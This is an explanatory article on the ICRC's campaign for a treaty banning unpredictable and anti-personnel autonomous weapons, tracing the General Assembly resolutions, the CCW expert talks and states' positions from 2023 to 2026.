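# The International Committee of the Red Cross and autonomous weapons at the UN General Assembly, 2023 to 2026

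## How did autonomous weapons reach the General Assembly, and what part did the ICRC play?

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) is a humanitarian organisation in Geneva that protects and assists people affected by war. Since 2021 it has asked governments for a treaty that would ban some autonomous weapons and restrict all others. By then, diplomats had been discussing these weapons in Geneva for years, under an arms convention whose parties decide only by consensus. In 2023 the subject came before the UN General Assembly in New York, where a majority vote is enough. Austria prepared and tabled the resolution, while the ICRC could speak but not vote. The ICRC gave governments a detailed proposal and then, together with the UN Secretary-General, proposed a deadline for acting on it.

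### The weapon and the organisation

An autonomous weapon system (AWS) is a weapon that, once a person has activated it, selects targets and applies force to them without further human intervention. According to the ICRC, the system reacts when information its sensors collect from the surroundings fits a "target profile", a generalised description such as a heat or radar signature. The person who launched the weapon does not choose the specific target, and may not know what it will be or exactly when and where the weapon will strike.

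An armed drone is remote-controlled if a pilot watches the video feed and decides to fire, however far away the pilot sits. If soldiers send the same drone over a stretch of country to hit whatever matches the profile of a tank, and nobody approves the individual strike, it is an autonomous weapon. The two can look identical from the outside, which makes it hard to establish whether a strike was autonomous. In a March 2024 statement, *Future generations must be protected from the serious risks*, the ICRC noted that several companies claim their armed drones can strike autonomously, and that some claim theirs have already done so in current wars. It found the claims of use extremely difficult to verify, but judged that the infrastructure exists.

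The ICRC, founded in 1863, describes itself (2021) as impartial, neutral and independent, and as the originator of the Geneva Conventions. These treaties are at the core of international humanitarian law (IHL), which limits how wars are fought. The 1949 Conventions give the ICRC its mandate, which includes visiting prisoners of war. The ICRC also has a long history with weapons treaties. It convened experts on blinding lasers years before states banned them in 1995, and it campaigned for the 1997 treaty against anti-personnel mines. The ICRC (2026) cites the laser ban and the St. Petersburg Declaration of 1868 on exploding bullets as proof that states can outlaw a weapon before the suffering it causes has become clear. The comparison makes the present task look a little easier than it is, because an exploding bullet is one device, whereas autonomy is a function that engineers can add to many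 weapons.

On 16 October 1990, the UN General Assembly invited the ICRC to take part in its proceedings as an observer. The resolution, which 138 member states sponsored, passed without a vote (ICRC, 1990). The Assembly cited the ICRC's mandates under the Geneva Conventions as its reason.

### Geneva and New York

The Geneva talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. Its rules on particular weapons are in separate protocols. *Conference Makes No Progress on Robotic Weapons*, published by the Arms Control Association, explains that a ban on autonomous weapons would be another protocol, alongside those on incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Since 2017 the parties have left the subject to a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE). Brazil, which chaired the group in 2022 and 2023, has described it as in practice an open-ended working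 group in which observer states, the ICRC and non-governmental organisations participate actively. The GGE and the CCW meetings above it work by consensus, so any single party can block a decision.

Unlike the CCW, the General Assembly decides by vote, so no state can block a draft alone. All 193 UN members have one vote each, including more than sixty that have never joined the CCW. Drafts on disarmament go first to the First Committee, where every member also has a vote, and then to the full Assembly. Assembly resolutions are not legally binding, but the Assembly can use them to make recommendations, request a report or put an item on the next year's agenda. It can also use them to set up treaty negotiations, and that possibility explains much of the resistance to the 2023 text, even though the text did not set up any.

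### What the ICRC proposed in May 2021

The ICRC had urged states since 2015 to agree on limits. On 12 May 2021 it went further and recommended new legally binding rules, which its president at the time, Peter Maurer, announced in a speech to diplomats, according to Article 36's *ICRC calls for new legal rules on autonomous weapons*. The proposal has three parts:

1. A ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons, meaning those whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. The ICRC's chief reason is that such effects are indiscriminate.
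2. A ban on autonomous weapons designed or used to apply force against people. The ICRC rests this on ethics and also on the law that protects civilians and fighters who are *hors de combat*, that is, wounded, captured or surrendering.
3. Restrictions on all the rest. States could confine the weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks, and to places where no civilians are present. They could limit how long, how widely and on what scale a system operates, and require that a human supervise it and be able to switch it off in time.

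The second ban would restrict armed forces the most, because it would cover any autonomous weapon that targets people, even a very accurate and well-understood one that might be allowed under the first.

Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, told Defense One (2021) that many states were likely to take their cues from the ICRC. By December 2021 the GGE's chair, Ambassador Pecsteen of Belgium, had built a draft report around the two-part structure of bans and restrictions, with one track for unacceptable systems and another for systems that need regulation. It is hard to say how much of this was due to the ICRC, since others were making similar arguments.

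### The failure of December 2021

Pecsteen's draft would also have given the GGE a mandate for 2022 to "negotiate an instrument". The draft's substance was removed on the last day of the group's meeting. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that campaigns for a treaty, reported in *GGE pushes decisions to critical Review Conference* that a small group of states, including the United States, the United Kingdom, India and Russia, had used the consensus rule to remove it.

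That left the matter to the Sixth Review Conference, the periodic high-level meeting of the CCW parties, which met from 13 to 17 December. The ICRC and several non-governmental organisations had pushed to begin work on a treaty, according to Al Arabiya English's *UN talks adjourn without deal to regulate 'killer robots'* (2021). The conference agreed only to continue discussions. Human Rights Watch (2021), which advocates a ban, wrote that most countries wanted negotiations but that the meeting settled for a mandate to "consider proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures."

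Accounts differ on who was to blame. The Japan Times put Japan and the United States first, while the Arms Control Association singled out Russia for blocking the expert group's report earlier in the year. The difference matters less under a consensus rule, because any one of these governments could have produced the same result.

### From a joint statement to a joint appeal

Ten months later, on 21 October 2022, Austria read the *Joint Statement on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) to the First Committee in New York on behalf of 70 states, including the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan. The states pointed to growing agreement on an approach that would prohibit autonomous weapons that cannot comply with IHL and regulate other types. They urged all UN members, not only the CCW parties, to address the issue more intensively.

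This was much less than the ICRC wanted. A ban on weapons that cannot be used lawfully adds little to existing law, and the 70 states did not propose a ban on autonomous weapons that target people or say whether new rules should be binding. Article 36, a British organisation that works on weapons law, observed in *Ground-breaking UN joint statement on autonomous weapons* that Austria had drafted the text for broad appeal and left contentious points unresolved. This presumably allowed the United States and the United Kingdom to sign.

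On 5 October 2023, UN Secretary-General António Guterres and ICRC President Mirjana Spoljaric issued a joint call for world leaders to open negotiations on a legally binding instrument and finish them by 2026. The call mostly repeated the ICRC's 2021 proposals in stronger language, describing the autonomous targeting of humans by machines as "a moral line that we must not cross".

They also gave an example that was not in the 2021 recommendations. They wrote that it would be unacceptably dangerous to let machine learning algorithms control autonomous weapons, because such algorithms are unpredictable software that "writes itself". That description is loose, since engineers write the training procedure and the software then adjusts itself to data. But the behaviour of such software is hard to foresee in conditions unlike those of its training, which is enough to support their argument.

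Guterres and Spoljaric argued that general rules leave states free to disagree about how those rules apply to autonomous weapons, and that a specific agreement would settle how they apply. They did not claim that these weapons fall outside existing law.

They did not say where negotiations should take place, but listed the Human Rights Council, the CCW and the General Assembly as bodies where the groundwork had been done. Governments already disagreed about the choice of forum, and would soon say so in the First Committee.

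### Resolution 78/241

Work on the Assembly's resolution was under way before the joint appeal. According to Stop Killer Robots, an initial consultation on the resolution took place in Geneva on 20 September, two weeks before the appeal. Automated Decision Research's *Overview of submissions to the UNSG report on lethal autonomous weapons* (2024) describes the appeal first and then the resolution, and in March 2024 the ICRC told the GGE that the vote "mirrored" the appeal. These accounts can make the resolution look like a response to the appeal, which may have helped to win votes but did not start the initiative.

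Austria submitted the draft resolution *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2023) in October with 26 other states, and 16 more joined later, according to the UN's catalogue entry. The First Committee approved it on 1 November, and the full General Assembly adopted it on 22 December by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions. It was the Assembly's first resolution on the subject.

In the preamble to *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2023), the UN General Assembly affirmed that international law, in particular the UN Charter, IHL and human rights law, applies to autonomous weapons. It expressed concern about an arms race, a lower threshold for conflict and the spread of the weapons to armed groups. It also acknowledged that new technologies might help protect civilians in some circumstances. The Assembly listed the ICRC among the bodies whose contributions it valued.

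The operative part has four paragraphs. The Assembly stressed the urgent need to address the challenges of autonomous weapons, "in particular through" the GGE. It asked the Secretary-General to collect the views of member and observer states, including on the role humans should play in the use of force, and to submit a substantive report at the next session. It also asked him to invite views from the ICRC, regional organisations, civil society, scientists and industry, and the ICRC made a written submission in response in March 2024. Finally, the Assembly put the subject on the following year's agenda.

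The Assembly shared the urgency of the joint call but did not repeat its demand. It did not open negotiations or call for anyone else to open them, and the resolution does not contain the words "legally binding instrument" or the year 2026. The Assembly also did not define an autonomous weapon or declare any kind of autonomous weapon unacceptable.

### Why some states voted against it

Even so, Belarus, India, Mali, Niger and Russia voted no in the First Committee, though Niger switched to an abstention in December. Only Russia and India explained their opposition at the meeting, and the verbatim record of the UN General Assembly's *First Committee 28th meeting* (2023) gives their reasons.

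Russia opposed moving the subject to the United Nations. It called the GGE the only and best place for it, because the states active in developing the technology take part and because the group balances humanitarian concerns against defence interests. It said the GGE was operating successfully and that a move would undermine its work, though Russia itself had reportedly obstructed the group in 2021. Russia also found the draft one-sided because the sponsors had not mentioned that autonomous weapons can, in Russia's view, outperform human operators and reduce the likelihood of error. It held that existing law applies in full and needs no updating, and it opposed any binding instrument or moratorium.

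India's case was narrower. It wanted the GGE to reach common understandings first, especially on definitions, and thought a parallel process would duplicate effort and resources. It also complained that the draft went beyond *lethal* autonomous weapons and included ideas that states had not agreed on, such as regional stability. The duplication argument has some force for a CCW party like India, but less for states outside the convention. Indonesia voted yes partly because the resolution would bring those states into the discussion.

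Several governments that abstained shared these worries. China considered the CCW the proper venue and objected to the omission of the word "lethal", although it said it would support a treaty against fully autonomous weapons once the conditions were right. Austria responded to the point about lethality in 2024, telling the Secretary-General that the word has no basis in IHL because IHL protects civilians from injury as well as death. Israel and Türkiye both considered existing law sufficient. Yet Türkiye also said that autonomous weapons without meaningful human control conflict with IHL, while Australia, in its own reply to the Secretary-General, found no express requirement of human control in IHL. Guterres and Spoljaric had given this disagreement as their reason for a treaty.

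Australia and the United States voted yes, but both told the First Committee that the time was not right to negotiate a binding instrument and that they would not support a parallel process outside the CCW. They were willing to back a report from the Secretary-General that might be useful to the GGE. South Africa supported the resolution as a whole but abstained on the paragraph requesting the report, partly because of its cost. The 152 states that voted for the resolution in December included some that opposed treaty negotiations in any forum for the time being, so the total does not measure support for what the ICRC was asking.

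## What did the ICRC tell the Secretary-General in 2024?

On 19 March 2024 the ICRC sent Guterres the views that the General Assembly had invited in resolution 78/241. The seven-page *Submission on Autonomous Weapon Systems to the United Nations Secretary-General* is close to a draft treaty, with proposed wording for the main articles and a short rationale for most of them. The ICRC's bans and restrictions are essentially those it proposed in 2021, but diplomats could now copy clauses directly into a negotiating draft.

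### Control over what the weapon does

The ICRC accepted that existing IHL already limits autonomous weapons and prohibits some of them, such as those that are indiscriminate by nature. It gave two reasons for still wanting new law. The first, which it had also given in the 2023 joint call, was that a treaty would settle how the existing rules apply. The second was that those rules leave some humanitarian and ethical questions open, so a treaty would have to go further than current law on certain points. A government that accepts the first argument but rejects the second could agree to ban indiscriminate autonomous weapons, which IHL already prohibits, but it would have little reason to give up using autonomous weapons against enemy soldiers.

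The ICRC concluded that people must control a weapon's effects in each specific attack, though not necessarily the weapon itself at every moment. Under IHL, commanders must be able to direct a weapon at a specific military objective and limit its effects, and must weigh the expected civilian harm against the military advantage. They can't do this without a fair idea of what the weapon will do. An autonomous weapon can therefore be lawful if its designers and users have narrowed down in advance what it might hit.

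The ICRC was willing to leave the words "human control" out of the treaty, as long as the principle guided how states drafted and interpreted it. This was sensible diplomacy, because some governments dislike the term. In the replies that Guterres published with his own report in July 2024 (UN General Assembly document A/79/88), the United States wrote that a focus on "control" would obscure the real challenges, and Israel wrote that international law does not require human control over weapons.

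### Which weapons count as autonomous

Five cases show how the proposed articles work together. The first is a warship's defence system that shoots down incoming missiles by itself once the crew has switched it on. The other four involve an army's loitering munition, a drone that circles over an area until it finds a target and then dives into it. The army's engineers have set one version to target the radar signature of a tank and another to target human shapes, and they have built a third that keeps learning after launch. In the fifth case, the army wants to use the munition against civilian trucks carrying ammunition.

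All five involve autonomous weapons as the ICRC defines them, meaning weapon systems designed to select and engage targets "without the need for human intervention after activation". The target profile can describe a shape, a speed or a direction of travel as well as a heat or radar signature. The technology can be crude and need not include artificial intelligence, so the definition covers mines and some missile defences that navies and armies have used for decades. It excludes systems that are autonomous only in navigation, intelligence gathering or decision support, so software that recommends targets to an officer is not an autonomous weapon as long as the officer really decides. The ICRC addressed military AI more broadly in a separate submission in 2025.

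A weapons maker could try to escape the definition by adding a button for someone to press before each strike. The ICRC tried to prevent this by disregarding human inputs that do not "materially affect" how the system selects or engages targets. The State of Palestine made the same point at greater length in its own reply, using the example of a "mindless click" on a keyboard. Neither said how long an officer must look at the screen, or how much the officer must know, for a click to count as a decision. A treaty would probably have to address this.

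Several states objected to a definition this wide. They told Guterres that it should exclude air and missile defences, because these are defensive, run on deterministic algorithms and have caused no legal controversy. Russia wanted to exclude all ammunition, which might also exclude the loitering munition. But the wide definition would barely affect the warship, because its missile defence can comply with the rules that follow. In December 2025 the experts in Geneva provisionally settled on a similar definition, which covers a system that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator's intervention in those tasks, even if the operator has set the target's parameters (CCW GGE, 2025). Adding "identify" could exclude simple mines, since a mine that reacts to pressure can hardly be said to identify a target.

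### The two bans

A munition that keeps learning after launch would fall under the ICRC's proposed ban on unpredictable weapons. The ICRC would require that users can understand, predict and explain how a weapon will function in all normal or expected circumstances, especially what will trigger it, and that they can predict and limit its effects. The officer who launched the munition cannot meet this requirement if it changes its target criteria in flight. The same may be true of swarms, which can behave in ways that no single drone would.

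The ban does not automatically apply to software that engineers train beforehand and then freeze. The ICRC still worries about these systems when they are "black boxes" whose output nobody can explain. It asks for a "reasonable degree of certainty" about effects but does not propose a measure or test, and engineers and lawyers are likely to disagree about what is reasonable.

In the ICRC's text, the ban on anti-personnel systems covers any autonomous weapon that is designed or used so that a person's "presence, proximity or contact" triggers it, or whose target profile represents people in some other way. The wording follows the treaty against anti-personnel mines. This includes the munition triggered by human shapes, even if it works exactly as intended and only enemy soldiers are in the area. The ban doesn't cover the tank version, even though it will probably kill the crew, because its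 target profile describes a vehicle.

Both bans cover development, production, possession and transfer as well as use. They would also bind armed groups in civil wars on the territory of a state that has joined the treaty.

### Limits on the rest

Under the ICRC's proposal, the warship's missile defence and the tank-hunting munition would remain legal, but with restrictions on how many times a system may strike, and on where, when and in what situation it operates, partly to keep it away from concentrations of civilians. As far as feasible, a person would have to be able to supervise the system and switch it off in time. This is fairly easy on a ship, but a munition far behind enemy lines may lose contact with its operator. If nobody can switch it off, it would have to be able to destroy or neutralise itself, with a back-up that stops it working as an autonomous weapon once it no longer serves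 its military purpose.

Targets must also be military objectives by nature, which rules out the truck. IHL allows attacks on objects that contribute to military action through their nature, location, purpose or use. A truck full of shells qualifies through its use, and a pilot who has identified it may bomb it if the expected harm to civilians is not excessive. The ICRC's rule would bar an autonomous weapon from attacking the same truck, because it becomes a civilian object again once the driver has unloaded it. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, an ICRC position paper from October 2025, gives a similar example, in which a weapon meant for repurposed utility trucks could easily strike the same kind of truck carrying fleeing civilians.

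Armies would lose a useful capability, since much of what they want to hit behind the front is not military by nature. They could still attack the truck, because the ICRC's restrictions need not apply when soldiers use a system with autonomous functions in a non-autonomous way. An operator could steer the same munition into the truck by hand.

### Enforcement

The ICRC wanted each state to enforce the treaty at home, with criminal penalties for violations by people under its jurisdiction. States would also have to review the legality of new weapons before adopting them. The treaty might also require testing and training and include reporting and verification, but the ICRC did not want the bans to wait until negotiators had worked out how to verify compliance. It pointed out that the CCW protocols and the Biological Weapons Convention have no verification system.

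The biological weapons treaty is an awkward precedent because the Soviet Union ran a large secret weapons programme after joining it. Inspecting autonomous weapons would be harder in one respect, since a remote-controlled drone and an autonomous one may differ only in their software. This probably strengthens the ICRC's case for not waiting, because a reliable inspection method may be many years away. It also means governments would have to rely heavily on trust.

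### Should a machine be allowed to target soldiers?

The ban on anti-personnel systems is the hardest of the ICRC's demands for governments to accept. Campaigners had wanted it for some time. Article 36's *Targeting people* (2019) called for the same ban and warned that it would not be enough on its own. The ICRC argues for the ban on both legal and ethical grounds.

The legal argument is that a person's status can change between launch and strike. A soldier may be a lawful target when the munition is launched but wounded or trying to surrender when it reaches him, and IHL then forbids attacking him. The ICRC's 2025 paper explained that sensors would struggle to detect this change, because a soldier laying down a rifle and raising his hands may look much like one about to shoulder it and fire. States also disagree about the white flag, which France and Belgium regard as a sign of surrender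 and the United States and Canada as a request to talk. Civilians are also hard to assess, because a civilian who steals weapons from a base to sell them keeps their protection from attack, while one who steals them for the enemy loses it during the theft.

Opponents of new rules can answer that enemy soldiers are lawful targets even when they are asleep or retreating, and that the law already protects those who surrender, whatever the weapon. Israel, which considers existing law sufficient, told Guterres that a weapon's legality depends on the circumstances of its use as well as its capabilities. On this view, a munition that cannot recognise surrender is unlawful where soldiers are likely to surrender but may be lawful elsewhere. Russia repeated its argument that autonomous weapons can make fewer mistakes than people.

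Artillery makes this objection harder to dismiss. A gunner who shells a trench cannot see whether somebody in it has just raised his hands, yet the law does not prohibit artillery for that reason. The ICRC can reply that the gunner chooses a specific target, time and place, whereas the user of an autonomous weapon does not. But this difference is a matter of degree, since someone who activates a munition for two minutes over a known enemy position knows almost as much as the gunner. The ICRC wrote in 2024 that it finds it "hard to envisage realistic combat situations" without a significant risk of violations, which is a more cautious claim than saying that every such attack would be unlawful.

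The legal argument therefore justifies tight limits, and it justifies a complete ban only if armies would not keep to those limits. The history of landmines gives some reason to fear that they would not. According to the ICRC, states restricted mines in 1980 and tightened the rules in 1996, but a year later most of them decided this was not enough and banned anti-personnel mines.

The ethical argument would support a ban in all circumstances, even if a machine could one day recognise surrender reliably. The ICRC holds that killing people on the basis of a machine process undermines the agency of the person using force and the dignity of the person killed. This seems to apply to the crew of the tank too, yet the ICRC would allow an autonomous weapon to kill them. The ICRC points out that states have often protected people more strictly than objects, as with exploding bullets and blinding lasers.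 But by its own account, states did so because of unnecessary suffering or indiscriminate effects, so these precedents do not show that they accepted an argument from dignity.

In a June 2026 advocacy paper, the ICRC (2026) also replied to the claim that new weapons are more precise, writing that today's most technologically sophisticated wars have brought widespread devastation and no better outcomes for civilians. These outcomes are weak evidence about autonomy, because they also depend on what commanders choose to bomb and how much risk to civilians they accept.

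A better reason to adopt the ban is that few armed forces would currently have to give up anti-personnel systems they rely on. In its 2025 paper, the ICRC describes current practice as the use of autonomous weapons against objects such as missiles, radars and warships, mostly where there are no civilians. The ban would affect more armed forces once more of them have bought anti-personnel systems.

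### What Guterres did with the replies

The ICRC influenced Guterres's report of 1 July 2024 mostly through states. The summary chapters cover only what states wrote, while a shortened version of the ICRC's submission is in an annex. But Ireland had adopted the ICRC's definition word for word, and other states had drawn on it. The report also lists, among the measures that states proposed, restricting targets to military objectives by nature.

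Automated Decision Research counted 58 replies from states and groups of states, 49 of them from individual states:

| Position | Replies, out of 58 |
|---|---|
| Some form of prohibition or regulation | 47 |
| A standard of human control | 36 |
| Negotiation of a legally binding instrument | 35 |
| A ban on systems that target people | 12 |

Governments with an interest in the subject were presumably more likely to write, and those that did not mention a ban on targeting people may still support one. Even so, far more governments openly supported a treaty than openly supported including this ban, which the ICRC considers essential.

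Many states told Guterres that they favoured a "two-tier approach" of bans and regulations, but they did not all mean the same thing by it. The United States and six allies had drafted two-tier articles based on existing IHL, which would rule out weapons that cannot be used lawfully and list good practice for the rest. These fell far short of the new prohibitions the ICRC wanted. Italy wanted a new CCW protocol with two tiers. Japan accepted similar categories but wanted "effective rules" rather than legally binding ones. Russia still opposed any new limits and thought even a code of conduct premature.

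Guterres sided with those who wanted a treaty and repeated his call for one by 2026. In his conclusions he called machines with the power to take human lives "politically unacceptable and morally repugnant" and said that international law should ban them. He described the treaty's contents more loosely than the ICRC had. It would prohibit systems that function without human control or oversight and cannot comply with IHL, and regulate all others. He also repeated that machines must not target humans but, unlike the ICRC, did not make this a separate article. He asked the CCW parties to complete their work as soon as possible, encouraged the General Assembly to continue its own, and suggested that states hold informal consultations, but he did not say which body should negotiate the treaty.

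### How the ICRC's proposal changed

In its October 2025 position paper, the ICRC kept its definition and both bans. It set aside the ethical case and concentrated on IHL, where it now took firmer positions on several points.

The ICRC argued that an attack begins when a person activates the weapon, though it acknowledged that lawyers disagree. The officer who launches the tank-hunting munition must then judge in advance every strike it might make, over the whole area and for as long as it is active. That is feasible only if the area is small and the time short. The ICRC added that if an ordinary weapon would allow soldiers to warn civilians or call off the strike, the law may oblige them to use it instead of the autonomous one. It also concluded that weapons that learn during an attack would probably be indiscriminate by nature, and so already illegal.

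The ICRC's proposed limit on where autonomous weapons may operate also became stricter. In 2024 the ICRC had asked states to avoid "concentrations of civilians", a phrase with precedents in older treaties. In 2025 it returned to its 2021 position that autonomous weapons should be used only where there are no civilians or civilian objects. An army might have been allowed to fly the munition over thinly populated farmland under the 2024 wording, but not under the 2025 wording.

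The ICRC wrote the August 2026 working paper for the narrower purpose of influencing the GGE's final report. The group's chair had circulated a first draft on 7 July, according to a United Nations (2026) transcript. The ICRC welcomed much of the draft in its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). The draft included a ban on using systems whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit as IHL requires, which covers much of the ICRC's proposed ban on unpredictable weapons. It also explicitly required human judgement and control, a requirement the ICRC had been prepared to do without in 2024.

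The draft left out two of the ICRC's demands. It had no ban on anti-personnel systems, and it no longer restricted autonomous weapons to targets that are military objectives by nature, a restriction the chair's December 2025 text had still included. The ICRC proposed a sentence for each. Its wording for the anti-personnel ban was almost the same as in 2024, but it now mentioned only development and use, not production, stockpiling or transfer.

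It also contained new arguments. Police forces might acquire anti-personnel systems, although human rights law allows police to use force only as a last resort. Armed groups and criminals might also acquire these systems. The working paper briefly mentioned an older point, the danger of denying quarter, which means fighting so as to leave no survivors. The ICRC had explained in the 2025 paper that a swarm might do this if it kept striking soldiers who were already wounded.

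The ICRC called the draft a "strong and sufficient basis" for negotiations and supported starting them even if neither of the two missing clauses was added first. It evidently preferred to seek the clauses during treaty talks rather than risk having no talks. It was now asking states to begin negotiating a treaty in 2027, although its president had asked them in 2023 to finish one by 2026.

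## What has the ICRC said in the First Committee, and what did the resolutions change?

The ICRC addresses the First Committee each October in a single statement that covers all its concerns about weapons, from landmines to nuclear arms. Autonomous weapons get a few paragraphs at most, and in 2025 they got one sentence. The ICRC's main request remained a treaty that bans unpredictable and anti-personnel autonomous weapons and restricts the others. But by 2025 its speaker had stopped mentioning the 2026 deadline and referred instead to the draft being developed in Geneva. The General Assembly requested a report in 2023 and a meeting in 2024, and in 2025 it urged the CCW parties to finish their work.

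### 2023 and 2024

The joint call of October 2023 set 2026 as the deadline for a finished treaty. The resolution that followed only asked Guterres for a report, but it led dozens of governments to put their positions in writing. Laurent Gisel, who heads the ICRC's unit on arms and the conduct of hostilities, cited these replies in a speech to the committee on 17 October 2024, which the ICRC published as *Let us remember that disarmament saves lives, curbs arms race* (2024). He said they showed "broad support for the development of new international law" and that states now had to act on it. Support for some kind of regulation was broad, but fewer governments had asked for negotiations on a binding treaty.

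Gisel mentioned the 2026 deadline twice. He wanted the GGE in Geneva to complete its mandate as soon as possible, and states to develop its "rolling text" into the basis of a binding instrument. The rolling text is a draft of possible treaty elements that the group's Dutch chair revises as the talks go on. He also wanted the Assembly to hold informal consultations in New York, as Guterres had suggested. Gisel argued that because the Assembly has almost universal membership and a wide remit, it could "support and accelerate" the experts' work by taking up aspects of autonomous weapons that they had not concentrated on. He did not ask the Assembly to negotiate the treaty itself, but he left that possibility open by saying that this was "no time to limit options" and that states must use "every available avenue".

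On 2 December 2024 the Assembly adopted resolution 79/62, which mandated the consultations for the following year. Stop Killer Robots (2024) had told the First Committee in October that the draft was a positive step because it would widen the discussion. The campaign also counted more than 120 states that had called for negotiations on a binding treaty. That is well over half of the UN's 193 members. If all of them had voted for negotiations, the Assembly could probably have opened them itself, but Austria and its co-sponsors did not propose this.

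### The New York consultations of May 2025

The consultations took place on 12 and 13 May 2025, and 96 states attended, according to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025). That is about half of the UN's members, although the meeting had no power to make decisions. Guterres and Spoljaric were among the opening speakers, and the chair of the GGE then briefed the delegates.

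Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that monitors UN meetings, preserves the agenda in its collection *Statements to the 2025 Informal Consultations on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025). Delegates discussed legal and humanitarian questions, which are the usual subject of the Geneva talks, but they also held separate sessions on security, technology and ethics. The GGE has less room for these because its job is to draft elements of an instrument under a convention about the conduct of war. A weapon could satisfy every rule in the Geneva draft and still make war more likely, for example if two countries' systems reacted to each other at a border before any officer could step in. The ethics session mattered particularly to the ICRC because its case for a complete ban on targeting people with autonomous weapons rests largely on ethics.

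Austria (2025) presented the meeting as a help to the CCW talks in Geneva. It called the discussion "an important bridge" between the Assembly and the CCW, and suggested that states outside the convention might join it or take part as observers. The ICRC went further in the working paper it sent to the First Committee that autumn, citing the New York consultations and the written replies of 2024 as evidence of broad support for new law. It did not say how many states had spoken for a treaty at the consultations.

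### One sentence in October 2025

Gisel spoke again on 17 October 2025. By then, 42 countries had declared in a joint statement that they were ready to negotiate within the CCW and that the rolling text was a sufficient basis for doing so. Brazil had read out the statement at the GGE's September session. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) records how the number of countries grew over the following year.

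In the ICRC's *Statement to the First Committee* (2025), Gisel supported the growing number of governments that wanted to take the GGE's progress further and "move quickly to negotiate a legally binding instrument". He said nothing else about autonomous weapons. A year earlier he had repeated the ICRC's own appeal, including its date and its two proposed bans. This time he presented the ICRC as a supporter of what many governments already wanted, and he didn't mention the date, the bans or the General Assembly.

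The ICRC's policy had not changed. Its *Working paper by the International Committee of the Red Cross* (2025) repeated the 2026 deadline and both bans, welcomed the statement of the 42 states, and asked governments to use "all available channels, including the CCW and the General Assembly". But Gisel had only one sentence to give to the subject, and he used it on the Geneva talks. The deadline had also become hard to defend publicly, since only fourteen months remained and no negotiations had begun. Some diplomats still held to it, and several delegates recalled the joint call and its date at a side event in New York that month, according to *Briefing by the Chair of the CCW GGE on LAWS* (2025), an account by the UN's disarmament office, UNODA.

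Gisel spent much of his speaking time defending existing treaties. One state had left the convention against cluster munitions, and six had announced that they would withdraw from or suspend the treaty against anti-personnel mines. "And where would it end?" he asked. "With the Geneva Conventions themselves?" This was a problem for the campaign on autonomous weapons, because the mine treaty is the ICRC's model for its proposed ban on systems that target people. A government that feels threatened enough to bring back mines is unlikely to give up a newer weapon that might serve the same purpose.

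The ICRC answered in the working paper that such treaties are meant for wartime and make no sense if states drop them once they feel in danger. It also cited the fall in mine casualties. Mines killed or injured an estimated 24,000 people a year in the late 1980s, most of them civilians, and casualties have since fallen by more than 75 percent from their peak in the late 1990s. Clearance and the end of some wars presumably account for part of that fall, but the treaty helped to bring about the clearance. The figures are a good argument for keeping the mine ban, but weaker evidence on whether states would accept a similar ban on autonomous weapons, whose victims nobody has yet been able to count.

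### What the 2025 resolution asked for

Austria's draft for the 2025 session, known as L.41, had 31 sponsors when the committee voted on 6 November, compared with 43 for the 2023 resolution. The text is in the UN General Assembly's *Report of the First Committee* (2025). In the main paragraph, the Assembly called on the CCW parties to work towards completing the elements of an instrument, "with a view to future negotiations".

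Mentioning negotiations was some progress for the ICRC, since the Assembly had not done so in 2023. But the Assembly set no date for them and did not specify that the instrument should be binding, so a government could vote for the paragraph and later insist on a political declaration. The Assembly also chose not to schedule more consultations in New York. It only encouraged states to "conduct further exchanges", without fixing a time or place.

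The preamble, which gives the Assembly's reasons and makes no requests, went further. It now included the words "legally binding instrument", in a paragraph noting Guterres's calls for negotiations on a treaty of prohibitions and regulations. "Noting" a proposal is about the weakest way the Assembly can acknowledge it. The paragraph attributes the calls to Guterres alone, although he had made the best-known of them with Spoljaric, and it omits their deadline. The ICRC appears elsewhere, in a list of organisations that have made valuable contributions. In another paragraph, the Assembly reaffirmed the existing legal rule that nobody may use an autonomous weapon that cannot comply with IHL.

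Stop Killer Robots called it "extremely disappointing" that the resolution did not reflect most states' wish to start negotiations urgently. The campaign also described the text as a modest attempt to support the GGE "without prejudging its outcome", which suggests that the sponsors did not want to give any government a reason to abandon the Geneva talks in their final year. The group's mandate was due to end in 2026, just before the Review Conference.

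### Why the ICRC treats military AI separately

The Assembly opened a second line of work on 24 December 2024 by adopting resolution 79/239 on artificial intelligence in the military domain. The ICRC responded in 2025 with a separate submission to Guterres. It also covers military AI under a separate heading in its First Committee statements.

Autonomous weapons and military AI only partly overlap, because some autonomous weapons use no AI and much military AI does not fire weapons. The ICRC's main concern about military AI is decision-support software, which might sort through surveillance data and suggest targets to an officer. It gives three reasons in the 2025 working paper: people find it hard to predict or understand how such systems arrive at their output, good data is scarce in war zones, and users tend to trust a machine too much.

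The ICRC mostly wants armies to apply existing law to this software, and it does not ask states to ban it. In 2025 it acknowledged that well-designed systems, properly used, may help reduce harm to civilians, a point Gisel had not made in his 2024 speech. It offered 16 preliminary recommendations, covering measures such as testing, legal reviews, user training and reviews after operations. The ICRC's *UN General Assembly 80th session*, the longer published version of Gisel's 2025 speech, asks governments to follow them up. The ICRC allows for new legal instruments if they prove necessary, but it has set no deadline for a treaty on military AI.

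This division probably helps the effort on autonomous weapons, because negotiators would need far longer if they first had to agree on rules for every military use of AI. The division is weakest when an officer approves the software's suggestions without really looking at them. The ICRC tries to cover this case through both its definition of autonomous weapons and its demand that decision-support software must not "hinder or replace" human decisions.

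In late 2025 the Assembly voted 167 to 5, with 5 abstentions, to convene informal exchanges in Geneva on military AI, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025). But it did not convene a similar meeting on autonomous weapons for the States that wanted to continue the New York discussion.

### The deadline year

In its June 2026 advocacy paper, the ICRC asked states to use a First Committee resolution to reaffirm "the urgency of beginning negotiations", and then to launch the negotiations at the CCW Review Conference in November. The committee's provisional timetable put its votes between 30 October and 6 November, so the committee could have adopted a strong resolution just before the conference.

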